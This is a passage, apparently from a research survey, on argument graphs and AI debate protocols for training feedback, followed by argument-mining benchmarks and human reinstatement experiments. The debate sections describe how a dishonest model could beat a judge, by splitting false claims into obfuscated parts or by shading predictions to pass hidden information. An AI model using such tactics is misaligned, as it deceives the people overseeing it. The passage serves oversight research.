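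The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the policy also had a laboratory result confirming bacteria, that result would defeat b on its own, and the policy would gain nothing by hiding d.

The 2008 paper assumes a different motive, in which each arguer wants as many of its arguments accepted as possible. An arguer then never gains by hiding arguments if none of its arguments attacks another of its own, directly or indirectly. Rahwan and Larson also state the converse, that strategy-proofness requires this condition, but their proof covers only one graph and the general statement is false. An arguer whose only two arguments are a claim and an attack on it fails the condition, yet gains nothing by hiding either one, because the judge accepts exactly one argument whether the arguer reveals both or hides one.

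These results assume that an outside verifier stops arguers from making things up. Without the verifier, Rahwan and colleagues need the further condition that no argument outside an arguer's own set can defend that arguer's focal argument. Arguments in ordinary language almost never satisfy this condition, because someone can usually think up a reply to an objection. A policy that had no reason to suspect bacteria could invent c. Language models are good at producing plausible replies, so a scheme that lets them write arguments needs a way to check the premises.

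Competition can solve the problem of hiding, at least when the opponent is well informed. If the critic also knows d, it will reveal d, so the policy gains nothing by hiding it. Maher's *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* examines how collusion between arguers or spying on an opponent's arguments could undermine this. Grounded semantics resists both in the sense used in voting theory, which is that working out how to manipulate the system is computationally hard. This is weak protection for a small graph, because a computer can try every subset of the arguments.

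*A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* (Caminada) describes a two-player game that can also settle whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension, without anyone drawing the whole graph. A player can win the game for an argument exactly when the argument belongs to the extension, so one win proves membership. The number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of arguments the game builds up in that argument's defence.

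### One path through a tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models with a game of this kind. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate early might have picked Bali after two statements or Alaska after three.

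The full case for a destination is a tree of every point, every reply and every reply to a reply, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each will have steered the debate towards the weakest spot in the other's case. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a single professional move in the board game Go can still learn something about two professionals by watching one game to the end.

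So debate reaches a verdict from an argument graph without anyone having to write out the whole graph. Training still receives one bit, the winner, as it does from a pairwise preference. Debate is meant to make that bit correct on questions where a judge who only compared two answers would be guessing.

Irving and colleagues measure how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer by replacing the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one model proposes a solution for it to check, it can answer those in NP. Each further turn extends the range, because the judge can then decide whether some first move survives every reply, then whether some first move leaves an answer to every reply, and so on. When the number of turns can grow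 polynomially with the question's length, optimal debate answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. The proposer must also state the count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong. The other debater, the challenger, picks a half with a wrong count, and the proposer has to split that half in the same way. After ten halvings a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A hundred halvings are enough for the range below 2^100, which contains more than 10^30 numbers.

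The judge in this example does little more than add and test one number. The challenger has a much harder job, because it must count the primes itself to know which half contains the error. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play optimally and that the judge is never wrong about the last statement. The judge in the proof is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and a developer who relies on human judges can't make that choice.

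Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies. Their case for debate with real people and models rests on the claim, which they regard as empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They also hope, but do not prove, that training two models against each other will bring the models close to optimal play.

### When nobody can find the false part

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious difficulty now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many parts so that exactly one part is false and neither debater can tell which. Both may know that the claim is false, but the challenger can't point to the error.

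Suppose, for example, that the proposer claims 1,022,117 is prime. It is actually the product of two primes, 1,009 and 1,013. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing a factor, so the challenger knows the claim is false. The proposer then divides the possible factors from 2 to 1,010 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Only one of these ten claims is false. A computer can find it instantly by searching ranges this small. But for a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a method that would find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

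Suppose the proposer splits each disputed claim into ten parts and the debate goes down three levels, so there are 1,000 claims at the bottom, and one of them is false. A challenger who can only guess has a 1 in 10 chance at each level of picking the part that contains the error, so it finds the error in 1 debate out of 1,000. A proposer with a false answer therefore wins 99.9% of its debates, compared with 100% for a proposer with a true answer. The training signal for honesty would be that difference of 0.1 percentage points.

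The judge can't fix this by siding with a challenger who insists there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could make the same complaint about any long, correct argument, and true answers would lose.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the difficulty by making the proposer write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The challenger names one step it considers wrong, and the human judge looks only at that step. In an argument of 1,000 steps, the challenger checks all 1,000 and the judge checks one. The factoring trick no longer works, because a complete argument would need a line for every possible factor, and for a large number nobody could write that many lines.

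The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument gets. The strongest version relies on *cross-examination*, which lets participants question separate copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the exchange, making it harder for the debater to keep a lie consistent.

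Because human judges disagree with each other, the protocol has the proposer predict how they would vote. In an example from the paper, the proposer is a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the challenger objects, raters vote on the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

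Tiny misreports could still add up to a wrong answer over a long argument, so the guarantee depends on K, a measure of how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in the judgments. If the probability of each judgment changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than K points. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of K, and the method stops saving effort once K approaches the square root of the number of steps. For an argument with 1,000 steps, that limit is about 32, but K can be about 1,000 if every step must hold.

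A constant number of samples can still be large. With K at 1, the protocol as printed has the judge sample a disputed human judgment about 20 million times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument. They also checked the theorem by computer, in a version with different constants. A real training run would have to use far fewer samples and accept a weaker guarantee.

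The theory allows the judge to be noisy but not biased, since a step counts as correct if it matches what raters would say. The debaters must predict human judgments accurately, and the challenger must be able to check every step. The theorem proves that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that the models will find it by training against each other.

The writing is the greatest burden, because a model that submits a large software change would have to document why every line works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The 2018 version of debate was attractive because the debaters could skip almost all of this documentation and focus on one disputed detail.

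### Asking for odds instead of the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring back the splitting and give the opponent an easier job. This opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false part. It only has to state how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover gets a small starting reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with it.
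2. The prover calls the estimator's latest probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts. The prover gains if these imply that its call was correct, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover picks one part to pursue, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. At the last level a human judges the claim directly. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the human verdict, and in which direction.

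Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

In the ten-part example, one part is false and neither side can identify it. The estimator replies that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so it gives every part a 90% chance of being true. If this is the last level, the prover has to pick a part and call that 90% too high or too low. If it picks at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the part is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so its average gain is zero. Under the older rules, the same strategy would have won nine debates out of ten.

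But an estimator could try the same reply against an honest prover. Suppose the claim is true and depends on all ten parts. If the estimator says that exactly one part is false, it implies that the whole claim is false, which is completely wrong, but its estimate for each part is off by only 10 percentage points. The honest prover can expose those errors, but the reward for each is small because the error is small. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the stakes at every level by a factor ρ (the Greek letter rho). Arguing honestly is then the better strategy if errors in the parts never grow by more than that factor on their way up to the claim.

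This requirement is the stability condition. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Some cases:

- If the claim needs all ten parts to be true, ρ is 10.
- If 60 of 90 studies support a drug and the claim needs a majority, at least 15 of the 60 must be wrong before the majority is lost. That is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4.
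- If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the claim, the error could be in any of the 50, and ρ is 50.
- If the claim depends on one fact, ρ is 1.

The last case means that an argument can be stable even when a single fact decides it. The dispute over the antibiotics depends entirely on whether any symptom suggests a bacterial infection, and everyone knows to check the symptoms. An argument is unstable when it has many places where one fatal error could go unnoticed.

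The theorem guarantees *completeness*, which protects the honest prover, and *soundness*, which protects against a dishonest one. By completeness, an honest prover that can answer every question that comes up, and whose splits are ρ-stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average in a debate of d levels, however powerful the estimator. By soundness, for any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator with moderately more computing power can limit the prover's average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error.

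With ρ at 4 and three levels, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/256 of a point per debate, while one that is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus the error. Since a single debate can change the score by up to a point, it would take many debates to detect the difference in training. More levels or less stable splits shrink the difference further.

The estimator's computation is a harder constraint, because the bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 32,768 for five parts and about a billion for ten. Stable arguments tend to have many parts, because their stability comes from having more evidence than they need. A literature review that splits into 99 studies might have an excellent ρ, but the factor would be 2^297, far too large for the bound to guarantee a feasible computation.

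If an honest prover can find only unstable splits, it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the soundness guarantee doesn't depend on stability. But the stability requirement excludes correct arguments in which every step is essential, especially mathematical proofs. They suggest sending those to a program that checks formal proofs, such as Lean, and keeping this kind of debate for claims that rest on messy evidence.

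The soundness half of the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. It also assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then finds a good reply, so the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but it constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, which nobody would have. It leaves open whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

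### How little a judge can read

Human attention is limited, so in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Suppose the question is what a circuit of a million two-input logic gates outputs. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge can settle the dispute by reading about 23 bits, 20 for the gate's name and three for its output and inputs.

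The paper proves that this kind of saving is general. For every problem that efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This number can't be much lower, because when the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits.

These debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power, so the obfuscated arguments problem doesn't arise, and the judge is assumed to make no mistakes. The bit count includes only what the judge reads, not the thinking needed to evaluate it. A lawyer can read a pointer to clause 14 of a contract in a second, but may need the other clauses to judge whether clause 14 is sound.

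### Picking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition and drops the estimates. The proposer splits its claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. The challenger calculates how sensitive the split is, measured by ρ. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to that part. A human judges the last part.

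Suppose the proposer claims that most published papers support some statistical assumption, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers on that list don't support the assumption. A challenger who picks from the list at random will find a false entry at least one time in four, even with no idea which entries are false. Over three levels with the same stability, a proposer defending a wrong answer loses at least one debate in 64.

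The table compares three kinds of argument, each with 99 parts per split and three levels. The last column gives the number of repeated debates that would catch a wrong answer with 95% probability.

| How the claim follows from its parts | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching an error in one debate | Debates for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 parts must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |
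| A majority is needed, and 50 of 99 are claimed true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| A majority is needed, and two thirds are claimed true | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |

An honest proposer wins every question on which it has a correct answer and stable splits. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. This should make training easier than under the prover-estimator rules, where the right reply depends on the prover's choice. The challenger doesn't need to know which parts are true.

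A wrong proposer may still have a 63 in 64 chance of winning any single debate, though. The protocol also relies on humans judging the final claims correctly. If judges err at random, say on 2% of them, their errors average out over many debates. But if judges reliably accept a certain kind of false claim, a proposer can build its arguments so that the falsehood always ends up in a claim of that kind.

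Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but can't see how they reach their answers. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a false part, provided that the questions at the bottom all differ. This count includes human answers that the challenger predicts for itself, so shifting work from the judge to the challenger doesn't avoid the bound. When every part of an argument is essential, this means searching virtually all of it. A better protocol would have to exploit some regularity in how people judge.

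### Doing without the opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that a developer can count on having two equally able models, one of which argues for the truth. They instead have a single model prove its answer to the judge. This can't work for every task that relies on human judgment. If the answer depends on a thousand human judgments all being right, and nobody can predict them, the judge must check all thousand.

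It does work when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgments changed. The judge can then check a random sample of them. If the answer tolerates errors in 5% of the judgments, the sample needs to contain on the order of 20, however many there are in total. The version with this sample size protects against a cheating model with realistic computing power, but not one with unlimited power. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make answers tolerate such errors, for instance by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer.

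Their method requires a procedure fixed in advance, though its rules can use earlier answers to choose which judgments to collect next. That suits a grading scheme better than an open argument, where the model decides along the way how to support its claim. But the condition is close to the one Li and colleagues need. In both cases, a claim with more evidence than it needs takes little work to check, while a claim that fails if any one part fails takes a lot. A developer applying this to feedback would ask models for several independent reasons instead of one long chain of reasoning.

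### True arguments with a second purpose

A debater with the right answer can usually win in many ways, and it chooses which true arguments to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how a debater could use that choice. For example, a model that correctly recommends rest and fluids for a cold might choose true arguments that also give the user a good opinion of a particular painkiller. The verdict would be correct, and the model would not violate any of the guarantees above.

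In the doubly-efficient protocol, the proposer predicts how human raters would vote, and the judge overlooks small errors. Holland and colleagues show that the rules allow the proposer to shift each prediction by too little to lose the debate, and so pass on information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information per round is tiny and grows with the square of the shift, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They don't show that trained models do this.

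How much a debater's hidden purpose matters depends on how training uses the debate. If training uses only the verdict, the hidden purpose mainly affects the human judges. If developers also train on the winning arguments, which is how an argument graph would provide more than one bit of feedback, the debater's selection of facts becomes part of the training data. Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger test several rounds at once for a consistent lean. This limits shading but gives the judge more work, and it does not address a debater that selects its facts in some other way.

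## Measurements: how accurately arguments and attacks can be extracted from text

The theory so far assumes a finished graph, but annotators and AI judges write prose. Argument mining is the automatic extraction of arguments and their relations from text. Researchers have built test collections for it since about 2008, mostly from essays, debates and scientific abstracts. Comments on chatbot answers are a different kind of text, so scores on these collections are only a rough guide to how accurately a feedback pipeline would extract arguments and attacks.

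Suppose an annotator rejects the antibiotics answer with the comment "I read this one twice. It shouldn't recommend leftover antibiotics, because colds are viral. It could be a bacterial infection, but no symptom suggests one." A mining program goes through five stages:

1. Find the argumentative text. The first sentence contains no argument, so the program drops it.
2. Divide the rest into components, the separate statements that will become nodes. There are four here, two in each remaining sentence.
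3. Classify the components. The statement about what the answer shouldn't recommend is a claim, and the other three are premises, meaning reasons for or against something.
4. Link them. "Colds are viral" bears on the claim, the bacterial possibility bears on "colds are viral", and the missing symptoms bear on the bacterial possibility.
5. Label each link as attack or support.

Support and attack labels are easy to reverse by mistake. "Colds are viral" supports the annotator's claim but attacks the advice to take the pills, which is the graph's main argument. A program that copies the "support" label unchanged records the statement as a reason to take the pills.

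### Scores and human agreement

The best-known collection consists of 402 student essays, which Stab and Gurevych (2016) describe in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*. Fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of components in it are attacks, so a program that never reported an attack would be right about attacks more than 99% of the time. Researchers therefore use a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of reported items that are correct, with recall, the share of true items that the program found:

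F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a text contains ten attacks and a program reports eight, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class such as attack counts as much as a common one.

Agreement between annotators needs a similar correction. On the essays, annotators agreed about attacks on 99.6% of pairs, but two people who each marked a random 0.9% of pairs as attacks would agree on 98.2%. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.74 for attacks, 0.71 for supports, 0.83 for premises and 0.64 for claims.

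Even with 31 pages of guidelines and a kappa of 0.74, the annotators still disagreed often. When one annotator marked a pair as an attack, another agreed only 59% of the time, saw no relation 31% of the time, and marked a support 11% of the time. The annotators met to settle their differences on the 80 essays in the test set, while a single annotator marked the other 322. A program's score on the test set therefore measures how well it reproduces one agreed reading, and other readings may be just as defensible.

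### Results by stage

*Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) trained small open language models to copy out a text with tags around its claims and premises. *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq, 2025) trained similar models for the later stages, using the essays along with 650 abstracts of medical trials and 731 public comments on debt collection. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) gave the essays to Google's Gemini 2.5 without training it for the task. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) gave two large collections of online arguments to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also without training it for the task.

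The table gives macro F1 unless it says otherwise. The human scores come from comparing the essay annotators with each other.

| Stage | Text | Human | Older system | Recent language model | Recent result from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and divide | essays | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | Elguendouze and colleagues |
| Find and divide | election debates | – | 0.47 | 0.76 | Elguendouze and colleagues |
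| Find and divide | web discussions | – | 0.37 | 0.56 | Elguendouze and colleagues |
| Classify | essays | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | Cabessa and colleagues |
| Classify | medical abstracts | – | 0.93–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 | Cabessa and colleagues |
| Classify | debt comments | – | 0.83 | 0.87 | Cabessa and colleagues |
| Link | essays | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Cabessa and colleagues |
| Link | debt comments | – | 0.68 | 0.72 | Cabessa and colleagues |
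| Label given links | essays | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.96 | Cabessa and colleagues |
| Link and label | medical abstracts | – | 0.74–0.75 | 0.75–0.77 | Cabessa and colleagues |
| Link and label, untrained | essays | – | 0.52 (trained) | 0.59 | Baba and Chudziak |
| For or against a topic | online debates (UKP) | kappa 0.72 | 69% correct | 78% correct | Pietroń and colleagues |

Some of these scores overstate how well the recent models perform. The 0.89 for finding components in essays excludes words that the model miscopied, and the score is 0.85 once the texts are realigned. That is slightly below the 2016 system's score, although the older system only had to find where components begin and end, while the newer one also classified them. The 0.96 for labelling can't be compared directly with the lower human score, because the two tests cover different sets of relations.

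Links are harder to extract than components, and macro F1 understates the gap because it averages in the many pairs that are obviously unrelated. Human annotators score 0.95 on unrelated pairs in the essays and 0.76 on linked ones. If the best model also scores 0.95 on unrelated pairs, its 0.84 average implies about 0.72 on links. Cabessa and colleagues also gave their models the correct component boundaries and, for linking, considered only pairs within one paragraph. When one model had to link components across a whole essay without section markers, its score fell from 0.81 to 0.50.

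The score for attacks is lower still, with Gemini reaching an F1 of 0.43 in Baba and Chudziak's best set-up, compared with 0.63 for supports. The attack score is uncertain because the test set contains only 42 attacks. Baba and Chudziak had copies of the model debate the label for a pair while another model judged. Debating all 2,407 pairs corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. Debating only the 332 pairs for which the first model's label was uncertain corrected 84 and made 48 wrong.

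A feedback pipeline would have to run all the stages in sequence. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) built such a system with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On 42 short textbook arguments, it found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time, and two human raters gave its graphs an average of 2.96 out of 3 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness to the text. On the student essays, however, its F1 for links was 0.41 on a scale of 0 to 100.

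Much of that drop comes from the scoring, which requires every component to match the reference word for word. A component with one extra word counts as wrong, and so does every link attached to it. But long texts are difficult even without boundary errors. With the correct components supplied, the link score rose only to 23 on the essays, compared with 52 on the shorter medical abstracts. Comments on a single chatbot answer are probably closer in length to the textbook arguments, which is encouraging, though textbook authors choose examples for their clarity.

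### New subjects and new kinds of text

A program trained on essays may learn the essays' topics instead of how people argue. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested this on 17 English collections with four BERT-type models, a smaller and older kind of language model. The models only had to decide whether a sentence contains an argument. The average score was 0.79 when training and test sentences came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, 97% of the scores fell below that average and 62% fell below 0.65. Guessing would give about 0.5, because half the sentences contained arguments.

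They then deleted punctuation and words such as "because" and "against", roughly half of each sentence. The three standard models' scores on unfamiliar collections changed by at most 0.02, so these models had mostly been relying on topic words. Other failures arose because the collections define an argument differently, and a model can't match two definitions at once. Training on 16 collections and testing on the remaining one raised scores a little, to averages of 0.63 to 0.66.

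Large language models can do the task from instructions alone, without being fitted to one collection, but their accuracy still depends heavily on the kind of text. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 91.9% of arguments from debate websites as for or against a thesis, but got 78.0% on the UKP collection, where "no argument" is a third option. Pietroń and colleagues found that models missed implicit criticism and that their answers depended on the wording of the prompt. Voting over four wordings and using the models' stated certainty typically added 2 to 8 percentage points. Guida and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on more than 2,000 online comments and found good results overall, but systematic errors on long, nuanced or emotional comments, which annotators may well write when a bad answer annoys them.

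For-or-against labels also contain less information than a graph. In the antibiotics case, b and d count against the advice and c counts for it, but the labels omit that d answers c. If a program attaches all three directly to the advice, DF-QuAD gives the advice 0.375 instead of the chain's 0.3125. If new symptoms then remove d, the advice scores 0.5 with the flat list and 0.375 with the chain.

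### Judging a debate without the graph

Instead of extracting a graph, a developer might try having a language model read the discussion and weigh its arguments directly. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether the model's results would match those of a formal rule. They used debates for which people had already drawn the graphs: 19 from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against various proposals, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. Together the graphs contain 325 arguments and 303 relations.

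The researchers scored every argument with QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD, giving each a base score of 0.5. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) received only the text of the arguments, in the order people made them, and ranked them from strongest to weakest. Some prompts also included instructions to reason step by step and list the links. A listed link counted as correct only if both ends and the label were right.

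The table shows averages over the models. Rank agreement is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Prompt | Rank agreement, DebatePedia | Rank agreement, play | Link F1, DebatePedia | Link F1, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Step by step, no example | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
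| Step by step, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Step by step, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

With a plain request, the models' rankings had almost nothing to do with QuAD's. Three worked examples raised agreement on DebatePedia to 0.46, and GPT-4o alone reached 0.54. The examples came from DebatePedia too, so the models may partly have learned the typical shape of its debates, in which many arguments attach to one central claim. The gain on the play was smaller. (The 0.59 in the table leaves out Command R+, which produced no usable list of links there.)

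Scores on both tasks were lower for longer acts. With three examples, rank agreement was 0.43 on the act with 11 arguments, but 0.28 and 0.33 on the acts with 33 and 39. GPT-4o's link score was 0.90 on the shortest act and 0.39 on the longest.

The models also relied on the order of the arguments. When Llama 3 70B was prompted with three step-by-step examples, shuffling the arguments without changing the graph lowered its agreement from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. With a plain prompt, the four models' agreement with QuAD was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. Adding step-by-step examples removed most of this difference. Both effects matter for training because a policy that writes arguments controls their order and length.

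A model can judge arguments well and still agree poorly with QuAD. The models were prompted to consider logical strength as well as links, whereas QuAD with equal base scores ignores the arguments' content. A model that ranked a silly but unanswered argument lower would therefore agree less with QuAD. QuAD also produces many ties. In the paper's example, a debate about random breath tests, four of the eight arguments have nothing attached to them and those four all score exactly 0.5, yet a model has to list them in some order.

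Sanayei and colleagues tried two other large models. Llama 3.1 405B did better than its smaller relatives. DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025 trained to reason at length, matched the best of the four on the play but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, often breaking the required format. The tests of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 described earlier measured extraction, not this ranking task. Models have improved since all these experiments, so current ones would probably score higher. Human disagreement will still limit their measured scores, since agreement on the relations in these debates was only 0.70 to 0.74 (kappa).

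### From a wrong link to a wrong reward

Student essays in the collection have between nine and ten links on average. If a program gets each of ten links right with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent, the whole graph is right with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 0.7 per link, that falls to 3%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult texts. If so, more graphs are entirely correct than these figures imply, and the incorrect ones contain several errors each.

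A graph with an error can still produce the right verdict. The next table shows how single errors affect the antibiotics chain, d → c → b → a, with every base score at 0.5.

| Extraction error | Dung's verdict on the advice | DF-QuAD strength of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | rejected | 0.3125 |
| Misses d's attack on c | accepted | 0.375 |
| Misses c's attack on b | rejected | 0.25 |
| Misses b's attack on a | accepted | 0.5 |
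| Reads b's attack on a as support | accepted | 0.6875 |

(Dung's framework has no support relation, so in the last row the link simply disappears.)

If the program misses each of the three attacks with probability 0.1, it finds the complete chain 73% of the time, and Dung's verdict is right 82% of the time. If it found each attack only 59% of the time, the rate at which a second annotator confirmed an attack in the essays, the verdict would be right less than half the time.

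DF-QuAD tolerates a missed reply far from the answer better than Dung's rule does, but it is no more tolerant of a label next to the answer that is the opposite of the correct one. The last row shows the mistake from the annotator's comment, where the program did not reverse the label, and harmful advice gets a higher score than it would have with no feedback.

These errors don't cancel out over a large dataset, because both rules favour an answer with no recorded objection. If programs miss more attacks than supports, as the scores on essays suggest, most answers will be rated higher than their critics intended. Answers that people criticise indirectly would gain the most, since models miss implicit criticism.

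Mistakes in dividing the text also affect weighted graphs. Argument b has two parts, that colds are viral and that antibiotics don't act on viruses, and neither is an objection without the other. Stab and Gurevych chose not to mark whether premises work jointly or separately, so a program trained on their annotated essays cannot learn the difference. If the program splits b into two attackers of strength 0.5 each, DF-QuAD lowers the advice's strength from 0.5 to 0.125, whereas a single attacker of strength 0.5 would lower it to 0.25.

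QuAD has a further weakness here, which DF-QuAD avoids. When an argument has both attackers and supporters, QuAD averages a score based only on the attackers with a score based only on the supporters. If one attacker has reduced an argument from its base score of 0.5 to 0.25, and the program wrongly adds a supporter with a strength of zero, QuAD raises the argument's score to 0.375.

### Writing the graph directly

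Annotators could avoid most of these stages by writing the graph themselves. In an annotation tool, they might enter one objection per box, draw an arrow to the statement it answers, and choose "for" or "against". Nobody would have to guess where a component begins or what an annotator meant by "but". People would still draw different arrows, as the essay annotators did despite long guidelines, and leave out considerations that seemed too obvious to write down.

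A model acting as judge can also produce the graph directly, without first writing prose for another program to decode. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a language model writes the arguments and a separate program computes the verdict from them. Each argument points to the passage it came from, so a reader can check for invented arguments. People can also edit the graph. If a doctor adds that a patient can't tolerate the recommended drug, the program recalculates everything that depended on the recommendation.

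This removes the translation errors but not the model's own mistakes. The model can still omit the decisive argument, give a weak one a high base score, or state the same objection twice. The graph may also fail to show the reasons that produced the model's choice, as human explanations can. Pirozelli and colleagues saw considerable variation between the graphs their system produced from the same text on different runs. They suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent.

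Human correction would catch some of these errors, but it takes time. Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting a model's arguments takes people longer than doing the work without the model. If an annotator has to check every arrow in a training graph, an AI judge loses most of its cost advantage.

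## Experiments on people: whether they follow the formal rules and know their own reasons

Even if annotators write the graph themselves, the semantics may produce a verdict that they wouldn't reach from the same arguments, or the arguments may have played no part in their choice. Researchers have studied these two problems in separate experiments. The experiments on the semantics test whether people stop counting an objection once someone has refuted it. Most use graphs that contain only attacks, so they don't show whether people would let five mild points outweigh one serious objection.

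### A refuted objection still costs something

For *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010), Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues asked 20 people in Dubai offices and shopping malls to rate conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). One example starts with the argument that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The objection is that the battery is new today, so it works. The reply is that the garage was closed today, so the battery can't be new.

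Across six such sets, average confidence in the first conclusion was 5.9 when it stood alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply. Reinstatement therefore worked only partly, with people regaining about 63% of the confidence they had lost. Dung's framework does not allow partial recovery, but DF-QuAD does. Under its formula, the share regained equals the strength of the reply, so a reply of strength 0.63 would reproduce the result. This is only weak support for DF-QuAD, because the reply's strength can be set to match any partial recovery.

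The replies may also have been unconvincing. In a separate check with 18 people, the reply lowered confidence in the objection only from 5.1 to 4.1, which is roughly the middle of the scale. Someone who still half believes the objection has good reason to trust the original conclusion less.

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment online, and 103 people completed it. Confidence was 5.61 at the start and 5.21 after the reply, so the gap is real, though smaller than before. Rahwan and colleagues had suspected that hearing one objection prompts people to think of others. A second group saw all three arguments at once, which should have raised confidence if the surprise of a new objection were responsible, but their average was 5.12. A third group first read the general rules behind the arguments,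 such as that nobody can get a new battery from a closed garage. Their ratings were higher throughout, but the gap remained, and nobody has yet established its cause.

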